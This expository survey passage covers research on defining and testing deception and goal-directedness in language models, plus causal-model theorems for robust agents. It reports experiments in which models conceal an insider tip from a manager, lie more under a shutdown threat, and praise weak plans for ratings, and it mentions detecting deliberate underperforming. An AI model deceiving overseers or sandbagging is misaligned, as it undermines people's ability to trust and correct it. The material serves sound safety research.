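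Training on text prediction gives the model no incentive to change the user's mind, since the score does not depend on the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can still learn manipulative habits by imitating people, so looking for incentives in the training objective can miss those habits.

Suppose a model trained on users' ratings praises a weak business plan. It had an incentive to do so, and experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training on ratings can produce worse behavior. To test for intention, we could tell the model that the user has already submitted the highest rating. If it then criticizes the plan, that is evidence that it gave the praise to get the rating. If it still praises the plan, training may simply have given it a habit of praising people.

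To count as deceptive, the model must also not believe the plan is good. Finding serious faults in the same plan when advising an investor would be evidence of this. Deception also requires that the user gives the high rating because they falsely believe the plan is good. If the user then loses their savings, the loss is a side effect, because the model did not need it to get the rating. The loss would still count as harm when deciding whether the model manipulated the user.

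### Do inconsistent answers reveal beliefs?

These tests assume that a language model has beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it generates likely continuations of text and does not know that a person is asking or what effect its answer will have. A related objection is that models contradict themselves when the wording changes, so they have no stable beliefs or intentions.

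Ward, Yang and colleagues reply that belief and intention can be patterns in behaviour, which a model shows more or less consistently. They tested whether models that accepted "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" also accepted "blackbirds have wings". Some models were fairly coherent, but there was no clear trend across models. The researchers acknowledge that whether this is belief in a meaningful sense depends on accepting question-answering as a measure of it.

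Another of their experiments supports the objection. When the conversation contained many false answers, GPT-4's later answers became less truthful. They interpret this as GPT-4 showing different traits in different contexts. But to test for deception, we need to know what the model believed when it gave the misleading answer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured consistency in newer models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about what to do. They then tested whether a single number z, the model's inferred degree of belief, could predict its answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, their model was

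logit P(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j determine how the decision depends on belief.

In the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well. It ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, which also made different decisions depending on whether the same choice was presented as a probability threshold, a bet or a trade-off between errors. The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this effect.

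This is a good reply to the claim that language models are too inconsistent for talk of beliefs to be useful. It does not answer Shanahan's deeper objection, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also found that beliefs can vary between runs. When two models reasoned about a case at length before estimating probabilities, about half the variation in their estimates came from which line of reasoning they happened to generate.

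### Tests of deception in newer models

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. The researchers inferred what a model believed by asking it an easier question after its original answer. Beliefs can change during a conversation, so a later answer is uncertain evidence of an earlier belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that the easier question may have changed what the model favours.

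The same paper demonstrates the problem with an experiment in which two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named options across the whole range. Every run had reached the same internal state before that question, so the models could not have had a particular choice to report or lie about. When the prompt specified the secret choice, both models recalled it in all 160 cases.

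This matters for studies that treat contradictions in guessing games as lies. *Lying to Win* (2026) used parallel versions of 20 Questions and reported that, under a threat of shutdown, deception rose to 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 26.72% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while GPT-4o showed none. The threat evidently changed how two of the models answered, but if a model had never settled on a secret object, contradictory answers would not show that it was hiding one.

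The paper on deceptive mechanisms also tests more directly whether the prospect of misleading someone affects a model's answer. Gemma and Qwen played a trading system that had used an inside tip, and a manager called Amy asked whether it had received non-public information. The researcher measured how strongly each model favoured "No" before it produced an answer. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not already know about the tip than when she did. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

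This is close to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, but with the opposite intervention. Their test would make Amy's false belief certain, whereas telling the model that she knows the truth makes it impossible to mislead her. The results show that a recipient's knowledge can affect whether a model conceals something, but not what purpose the concealment serves.

A further comparison tested for that goal. Telling the models to maximize returns made them favour concealment more, which would make sense if they were pursuing profit. But the instruction had a similar, smaller effect even when concealment would forfeit the profit. In the positively framed version, the increase was 3 points instead of 12 for Gemma and 4 instead of 9 for Qwen. The comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs did not meet the study's standard. The models may have been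 playing the part of a ruthless trader, or may have misunderstood what concealment would cost.

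## Measuring goal-directedness in language models

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer on whether something is an agent, but a system can pursue a goal weakly or strongly, and well or badly. Researchers have since proposed two graded measures. The 2024 measure is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal. The 2025 measure is how much of its ability a system uses when given a goal. A clumsy agent that tries hard can score low on the first and high on the second.

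### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. To measure how much a goal helps, they need to specify what behaviour it predicts. An agent can pursue a goal imperfectly, so they do not assume optimal behaviour. Instead, for each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what is given.

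For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]).

The number β determines how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with respect to a utility U is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ_D (log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D))],

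where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, Pa_D is what the agent observes before decision D, and n_D is the number of options. In words, we find the goal-pursuing policy that best predicts the real one, and measure how much better it predicts than a guess that treats all options as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does this 80% of the time, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a policy that chooses at random, the average is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

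Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and an agent that cannot affect the utility always scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and his co-authors note that one could give such cases a negative score. Scores add up over decisions, so a long task allows a higher score than a short one.

### When the observer doesn't know the goal

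An observer may suspect that a recommender system is trying to influence a user's opinions but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness with respect to each utility function in a class and take the highest score. The class can contain every utility function over chosen target variables, such as the user's opinions.

The score depends heavily on the choice of targets. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system did. Scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. The target would have to be something the text affects, such as a file or a reader's beliefs.

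In the earlier recommender example, the optimal policy showed polarising posts to impressionable users and neutral posts to steadfast ones. It scores 0.69 with respect to clicks and 0.35 with respect to tomorrow's opinions. The second score is lower because a preference for polarised opinions predicts the choice perfectly for impressionable users but not at all for steadfast ones, whose opinions never change. In the variant where opinions don't affect clicks but the most popular posts still polarise people, the system shows those posts to everyone and scores 0.35 with respect to opinions, even though it has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. A positive score can therefore come from a regular side effect.

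The paper also proves that if the decisions can affect a target T only through some variables S, so that S d-separates the decisions from T, then the score with respect to S is at least as high as the score with respect to T. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also look goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of goal-directedness.

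When the utility function is known, an algorithm computes the score by adjusting β until the model policy achieves as much utility as the real one. When it is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm also adjusts the network's parameters. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

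| Squares in the goal | Score with the true reward | Score with an unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score with the true reward mostly fell because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming to succeed when many policies do well. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts that behaviour better than the true reward does.

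The experiments did not involve a language model. The method requires running different policies in the environment, which MacDermott and colleagues expect may be impractical in large environments.

### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The mouse scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but 0 is also the highest score available, so this score cannot show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this, since they interpret the score as the evidence of goals that certain variables provide, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

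A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and all three goals would lead to the same behaviour in the maze. An experimenter can tell them apart only by building situations where they lead to different choices, and there will always be finer distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone.

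### Taking ability into account

Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate motivation from ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell will score low however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

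GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀]),

where R is the total reward on a task, π is the system's policy and π₀ chooses at random. The maximum is over the policies π_c available to a system with the same relevant abilities.

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give an average height of 14 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (17 − 14), or two thirds. If a perfect builder would average 18 cm, the model's regret is 2 cm, but half of that comes from limited ability and doesn't count against it. A model can therefore make mistakes and still score 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

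### The block-stacking study

Everitt and his co-authors tested language models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models in the instructions that repeated measurements would help. For an 8 cm block, the standard error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

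There were four main tasks, which the researchers broke down into subtasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimate heights |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | List arrangements, evaluate them, pick the best |
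| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers first tested it on each subtask separately, then ran 10,000 simulations per setting. For information gathering, each simulation took the true block heights, added errors like those the model had made when it only had to estimate a height, and picked the two blocks with the largest resulting estimates. The simulated result was the true height of a tower built from those two blocks. For the other tasks, the simulations also used how many arrangements the model could list and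 how often it made mistakes in evaluating, selecting and building them.

The researchers queried eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask for each number of blocks. The researchers excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies. Developers have since replaced all eight models with much more capable ones, so the scores are of historical interest, but the method still applies.

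### Less care when measuring is only a step

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then chose worse blocks than they could have, given how well they were able to measure. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

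Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Neither did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but both scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well as they had in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly in that test but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

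The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers counted how many measurements each model took in the separate test, and when they made a tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a general trait of a model, at least in tasks involving blocks.

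Finally, the researchers tried to motivate and demotivate Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

Thomas Kwa, in a post headed *GDM paper*, objects that the best models already scored above 95%, so the tasks cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa adds that the method works only when we can calculate performance on a task from performance on its parts. The method might still help detect a model that isn't trying in a safety test, or is deliberately underperforming.

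Nobody appears to have repeated the study on current models. The nearest follow-up on prompts, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), tested five older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The researchers introduced varied tasks with short statements, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward or a warning that effort would make no difference. Discouraging statements reduced effort and quality in every model, while encouraging ones had mixed effects. This difference is hard to interpret because a model told that trying hard is pointless may simply be following an instruction. Nahum and colleagues also didn't compare performance with ability, so a model that failed to improve may already have been doing its best.

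### What does a low score mean?

This result has at least three possible explanations. The most natural is that the model could have done better but didn't fully use its abilities. The effects of the prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about its measurements both fit this explanation.

Poor planning is one possible reason a model does worse on a full task than on its parts. The model may be able to do each part but fail to see how much care each deserves. Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. The researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, which shows that the length of the conversation was not the main problem. Poor planning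 could still be a cause, because the researchers had decided for the models that each block deserved its own measurement task.

The other explanation is that the models had a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The study measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a model that skilfully balanced accuracy against length would have scored low. The maximum entropy measure could give the same model a high score if the measure's class of utility functions included a penalty for each measurement.

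Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave language-model agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. All the agents drifted from the original goal to some extent, though forceful instructions to keep to it reduced the drift considerably.

A high score is also ambiguous, because the researchers estimated ability from what models chose to do in the subtasks. In one published height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements, although it could have taken more. A model that is equally careless in the subtasks and the full task can score 1. The researchers also used the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a second indicator of goal-directedness, while treating the errors there as a sign of ability. A score of 1 therefore means that a model works as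 well within a large task as it does on the parts, which may be less than its best.

More goal-directedness is not always better. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-using agents on tasks where carrying on was unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to carry on in 80.8% of cases. Small models completed fewer of the harmful actions, but only because they were less capable. Someone who looked only at outcomes would again have mistaken a lack of ability for a difference in motivation.

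### Looking inside a model that navigates a maze

An agent can also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. If a model represents the exit as being on the left, going left is goal-directed even when the exit is on the right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases by combining behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internal activity.

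Researchers tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigated grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Across all grid sizes, the figure was 100% without internal walls and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right.

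In another set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of training interfering with the goal in the prompt.

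To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. One type of probe identified what was in each square with about 70% to 76% accuracy. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was poor at locating walls.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two of the four possible moves in an open grid are often equally good, so some mistakes will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded map also matched the model's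 overall behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the map and about 87% in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose a single position for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the match, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

Other probes predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. They predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. For sequences of five or more moves, the activity before reasoning was more informative. Reasoning seems to shift the model's internal activity from representing a rough overall plan towards representing the next move.

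A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect, so the study did not establish that the decoded maps guide the model's behaviour.

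The researchers had also planned to test grids in which the model could see only nearby squares. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, both did badly. They revisited the same squares, headed for known dead ends, and seldom reasoned about their earlier moves. The researchers dropped these tests because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

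### Changing a sub-goal from inside

The newer *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing causal evidence, though in a different setting. The researchers gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four operations to program in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) whose output indicated which operation the model would program next.

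In more than 90% of cases, the researchers could use this output to get a correct description of an operation about three tokens before the model began it. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same operation in that language. In another experiment, they made 250 heads read a different list of operations while the rest of the network read the original. The model switched to the operation on the substituted list about 94% of the time.

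These interventions show that the internal representation of a sub-goal affects what the model does next. They also suggest that a model keeps to a goal over a long text by repeatedly rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has done so far, rather than by carrying the goal forward.

Rajcic and Søgaard argued that goals are not directly encoded in networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify the task from a network's parameters. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead examined activity within a single network, where a sub-goal can have a consistent form even if another network would represent it differently. But their prompts spelled out every sub-goal, and they report that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet obstacles. The study therefore shows how a model represents the next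 step, but doesn't measure how persistently the model will pursue it.

### How closely the measures follow the diagrams

Maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined on a causal influence diagram and is zero if no path leads from the decisions to the utility. The 2025 measure doesn't need a diagram at all, only the average rewards of three policies. If a system's abilities were unlimited, the best policy available to it would be the optimal one, and the formula would become

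GD = 1 − regret / (V\* − V(π₀)).

The measure is therefore a version of regret that accounts for limited ability. It doesn't test whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, which is what the causal definition of agency requires.

The block-stacking results are still relevant to incentive analysis. Another reading of a block's height has value of information whenever it could change which blocks the model should choose. Readings were free, so an optimal agent would have kept measuring until the answer was clear. Most of the models stopped too early, even though they had been told that more readings would help. A diagram of the task would correctly show which information was valuable, but using it to predict these models' behaviour would have overestimated how much they measured.

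## Why robust agents must learn a causal model

The causal definition of agency requires a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change, but doesn't specify what the system must know to choose well. The system could learn how its environment works and calculate the consequences of a change. There might also be another way to adapt, since large neural networks adapt to many new tasks although nobody designed them to reason about causes.

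*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of decisions, an agent that does well under a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design and training. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out which old habits still work. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

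### Which shifts the agent has to handle

Richens and Everitt model a shift as an intervention on the environment. The basic kind is a local intervention, which replaces each value v of a variable V with f(v), where the rule f takes no account of any other variable. If σ stands for the intervention, the new probabilities are

P(v | parents of V; σ) = Σ P(v′ | parents of V),

where the sum runs over every value v′ for which f(v′) = v. Setting V to a constant is a local intervention. So is moving an object two squares to the right, swapping "yes" and "no", or leaving V alone.

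Other soft interventions can give a variable new parents. But making X depend on Y would create a loop if X already influenced Y, so anyone who describes such an intervention needs to know part of the graph. A local intervention makes sense in any graph, so an experimenter can tell an agent about it without revealing the causal structure that the agent is supposed to have learned.

A mixture of interventions, σ\* = Σ pᵢσᵢ, carries out intervention σᵢ with probability pᵢ. For example, random noise in a sensor reading is a mixture of displacements of different sizes. Mixtures let an experimenter produce any distribution over the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt also count hiding some of the agent's observations as a shift.

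The agent is a policy π(d | pa, σ), where pa is what it observes before making decision d and σ is the shift that has occurred. It knows the shift but cannot practise under the new conditions. Telling it about the shift makes its task easier, which strengthens the result. An agent that can manage without this information could also receive it and ignore it, so an uninformed agent has to know at least as much as an informed agent has to know.

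The proof makes two assumptions about the task. The first is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. More exactly, no descendant of the decision may be an ancestor of the utility node, where a variable's ancestors are everything that influences it, directly or through other variables. Richens and Everitt call tasks that meet this condition unmediated. Image classification and weather forecasting are usually unmediated. The second assumption, domain dependence, is that no single policy is optimal for every distribution over the environment's variables. Without this assumption, an agent could act optimally under every distribution while knowing nothing about the environment.

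The diagram must also include every common cause of its variables, although the agent need not observe them.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions, and suppose we know an optimal policy for every shift σ in Σ. Then, for almost all causal influence diagrams that satisfy the two assumptions, these policies determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over all ancestors of the utility node.

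"Almost all" means that if somebody drew the probabilities and utilities in a diagram at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, X might change how widely Y varies but not its average, while only the average of Y matters to expected utility. The agent's choices would then not depend on X, so nothing about X could be inferred from them.

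Theorem 2 allows for imperfect agents. Suppose that under every shift the agent's regret is at most δ:

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π\*_σ] − δ,

where π_σ is its policy under the shift and π\*_σ is the best one. Its policies then determine an approximate causal model P′, whose errors are bounded:

|P′(v | parents of V) − P(v | parents of V)| ≤ γ(δ).

The bound γ(δ) on the error is zero when the regret δ is zero, and grows linearly while δ is small compared with the best achievable utility. The approximate graph can lack arrows for weak influences, but every arrow it contains is correct.

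Theorem 3 is the converse result that anyone who has the causal model can find an optimal policy under any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount ε, the regret of the resulting policies grows linearly with ε. Other researchers had already proved the exact version of this result.

Theorems 2 and 3 together imply that learning to handle these shifts is equivalent to learning an approximate causal model. They also imply that an agent that is robust when pursuing one goal has learned the information needed to pursue any other goal that depends on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence. But the theorems show only that the agent has this information, and it may not be able to use it for a new goal.

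### Recovering the model of a faulty machine

The proof mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the point where the agent's choice switches. In an example with invented numbers, an agent must either stop a machine that may have a fault or let it run. Compared with letting it run, stopping gains 3 if there is a fault and loses 1 if there isn't. The agent makes the best choice under every shift, and an experimenter wants to find the probability p of a fault from these choices.

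On average, stopping is better than running by 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, so the agent stops the machine if p is more than 1/4. That single choice tells the experimenter very little. The experimenter therefore announces a mixture, which leaves the machine alone with probability q and otherwise makes it sound. The chance of a fault is now pq, and stopping is better by 4pq − 1. The agent's choice switches at

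q = 1/(4p).

If the agent lets the machine run whenever q is below 0.5 and stops it whenever q is above 0.5, then p must be 0.5.

To find out whether pressure causes faults, the experimenter sets the pressure high and repeats the test. The switch now comes at q = 0.3125, which gives p = 0.8. When the pressure is low, the agent lets the machine run whatever q is, because making the machine sound only strengthens the case for running it. The experimenter therefore forces a fault instead of making the machine sound. The chance of a fault becomes pq + (1 − q), and the choice switches at

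q = 3/(4(1 − p)).

A switch at 0.833 gives p = 0.1.

| Pressure | If the machine isn't left alone | Choice switches at | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Make it sound | q = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set high | Make it sound | q = 0.3125 | 0.8 |
| Set low | Force a fault | q = 0.833 | 0.1 |

Setting the pressure changes the probability of a fault, so pressure must cause faults. The three values also determine h, the probability that the pressure is high when nobody interferes. Since 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.5, h = 4/7. This step assumes that the model includes every common cause of high pressure and faults. The experimenter has recovered the whole model from one yes-or-no choice, without reading a pressure gauge or opening the machine.

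In larger diagrams, Richens and Everitt work backwards from the utility. They find the probabilities for the variables that affect it directly, use these to find the probabilities for those variables' parents, and continue until they have covered all of the utility's ancestors. To check whether one variable is a parent of another, they vary the first while holding fixed any variables through which it could affect the second indirectly.

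Some variables matter to the agent only as clues. Suppose the agent can see a warning light that comes on in a fraction *a* of faulty machines. With probability *q*, the experimenter forces a fault and lets the light respond. Otherwise, the experimenter ensures that the machine has no fault and turns the light on. When the agent sees the light on, stopping is better if 3*qa* exceeds 1 − *q*, so its choice changes at *q* = 1/(1 + 3*a*). If the choice changes at about 0.294, the experimenter can infer that the light comes on in 80% of faulty machines.

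An imperfect agent might not switch exactly where the two choices are equally good. If its regret never exceeds 0.1, it can make either choice when their expected utilities differ by no more than 0.1. With p = 0.5, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the experimenter would estimate p at between 0.45 and 0.56. Doubling the maximum regret roughly doubles the possible error. The experimenter would still discover that pressure causes faults, but could miss an influence that raised the probability of a fault only from 0.48 to 0.52.

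The method reveals nothing if the allowed regret is large enough. Stopping the machine loses at most 1, so an agent that always stops it never has a regret above 1. It can stay within that bound under every shift without knowing anything about faults or pressure.

### A simulation with 1,000 environments

Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which could influence the other. They drew the direction of influence, the probabilities and the utilities at random. They then simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret bound, and otherwise chose the better one. They gave the procedure the utilities and used it to infer the rest from the agent's choices.

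The researchers expressed the regret bound as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors appeared to grow more slowly than the regret, which is better than the worst case in Theorem 2.

A program calculated these agents' choices from the true model, so the agents hadn't learned anything. The simulation therefore tests how well the procedure works when choices are imperfect, and only in environments with two hidden variables. Researchers would have to test a trained system itself to find out whether it is robust enough for the procedure to work.

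### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, for the claim in its title. Richens and Everitt point out that the paper's theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial.

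In the faulty-machine example, half of the machines have faults when nobody interferes, and the best policy is always to stop. This policy is deterministic and gives the same answer for every state of the machine, so an agent could follow it perfectly without knowing how often machines fail or why. It would need to know these things only to choose well when conditions changed.

The 2024 theorem excludes trivial regulators by requiring success under many shifts and assuming that no single policy suits them all. It also limits what the agent must model to the utility's ancestors. A robust controller of the machine need not know the colour of the factory walls if the colour affects neither faults nor what the controller sees.

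### Did the proof assume its conclusion?

Causal inference researchers had already studied what an agent needs to know to adapt. Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim developed transportability theory to determine when knowledge from one setting carries over to another. The theory covers cases where all prior assumptions about the environment take the form of a causal graph. If agents could use only assumptions of this kind, their need for causal knowledge would be unsurprising.

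Neural networks can rely on other regularities, such as the fact that an object usually stays the same when it moves across an image. Richens and Everitt therefore do not restrict how the agent finds its policies or what data it learns from. Their theorem applies both to a program that calculates with a causal graph and to a network whose designers never thought about causes. This answers the objection that they built causal assumptions into the agent.

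The shifts do involve causality, however, because each one is an intervention. An agent that responds correctly to all of them in effect answers a very large number of causal questions. One could object that the conclusion therefore nearly restates the premise.

Richens and Everitt showed that an agent's optimal choices under shifts almost always determine the effect of every possible intervention on the utility's ancestors, including variables that nobody observes. Observation alone is almost never enough to settle all questions about interventions. The best objection is that the agent's answers appear to contain far less information than a causal model. The result holds even though the agent reports only which option is best, and never how likely a fault is or what pressure does.

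The result does not extend to counterfactual questions, many of which cannot be answered even with a complete model of interventions. Richens and Everitt suggest that models extracted from capable agents could support methods based on formal definitions of incentives, intention and deception. However, some of these definitions are counterfactual and would require additional assumptions.

### How demanding are the premises?

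Ten yes-or-no variables allow more than a million shifts. Each variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes or set it to no), which gives 4¹⁰ combinations before any mixing interventions or hiding observations. The proof uses only some of these shifts, and three series of tests were enough for the faulty machine, but the agent has to stay within the regret bound on every shift the proof uses. A good average score across many conditions doesn't guarantee this, because the agent can still fail badly under a few shifts.

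Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, though less. This is plausible, and the machine example supports it, since an agent that handles only shifts that leave the pressure unchanged still reveals the overall probability of a fault. But the three theorems don't cover this case, or robustness to shifts that introduce new variables, change the utility or alter which cases the agent encounters.

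The experimenter must also know the agent's utility. If stopping gained 1 when there was a fault and lost 1 otherwise, the agent's choice would switch at q = 1/(2p). A switch at q = 0.5 would then mean that a fault was certain, whereas with the original utilities it meant that a fault was as likely as not. Levine (2026) notes in a survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety*, that without further assumptions nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone.

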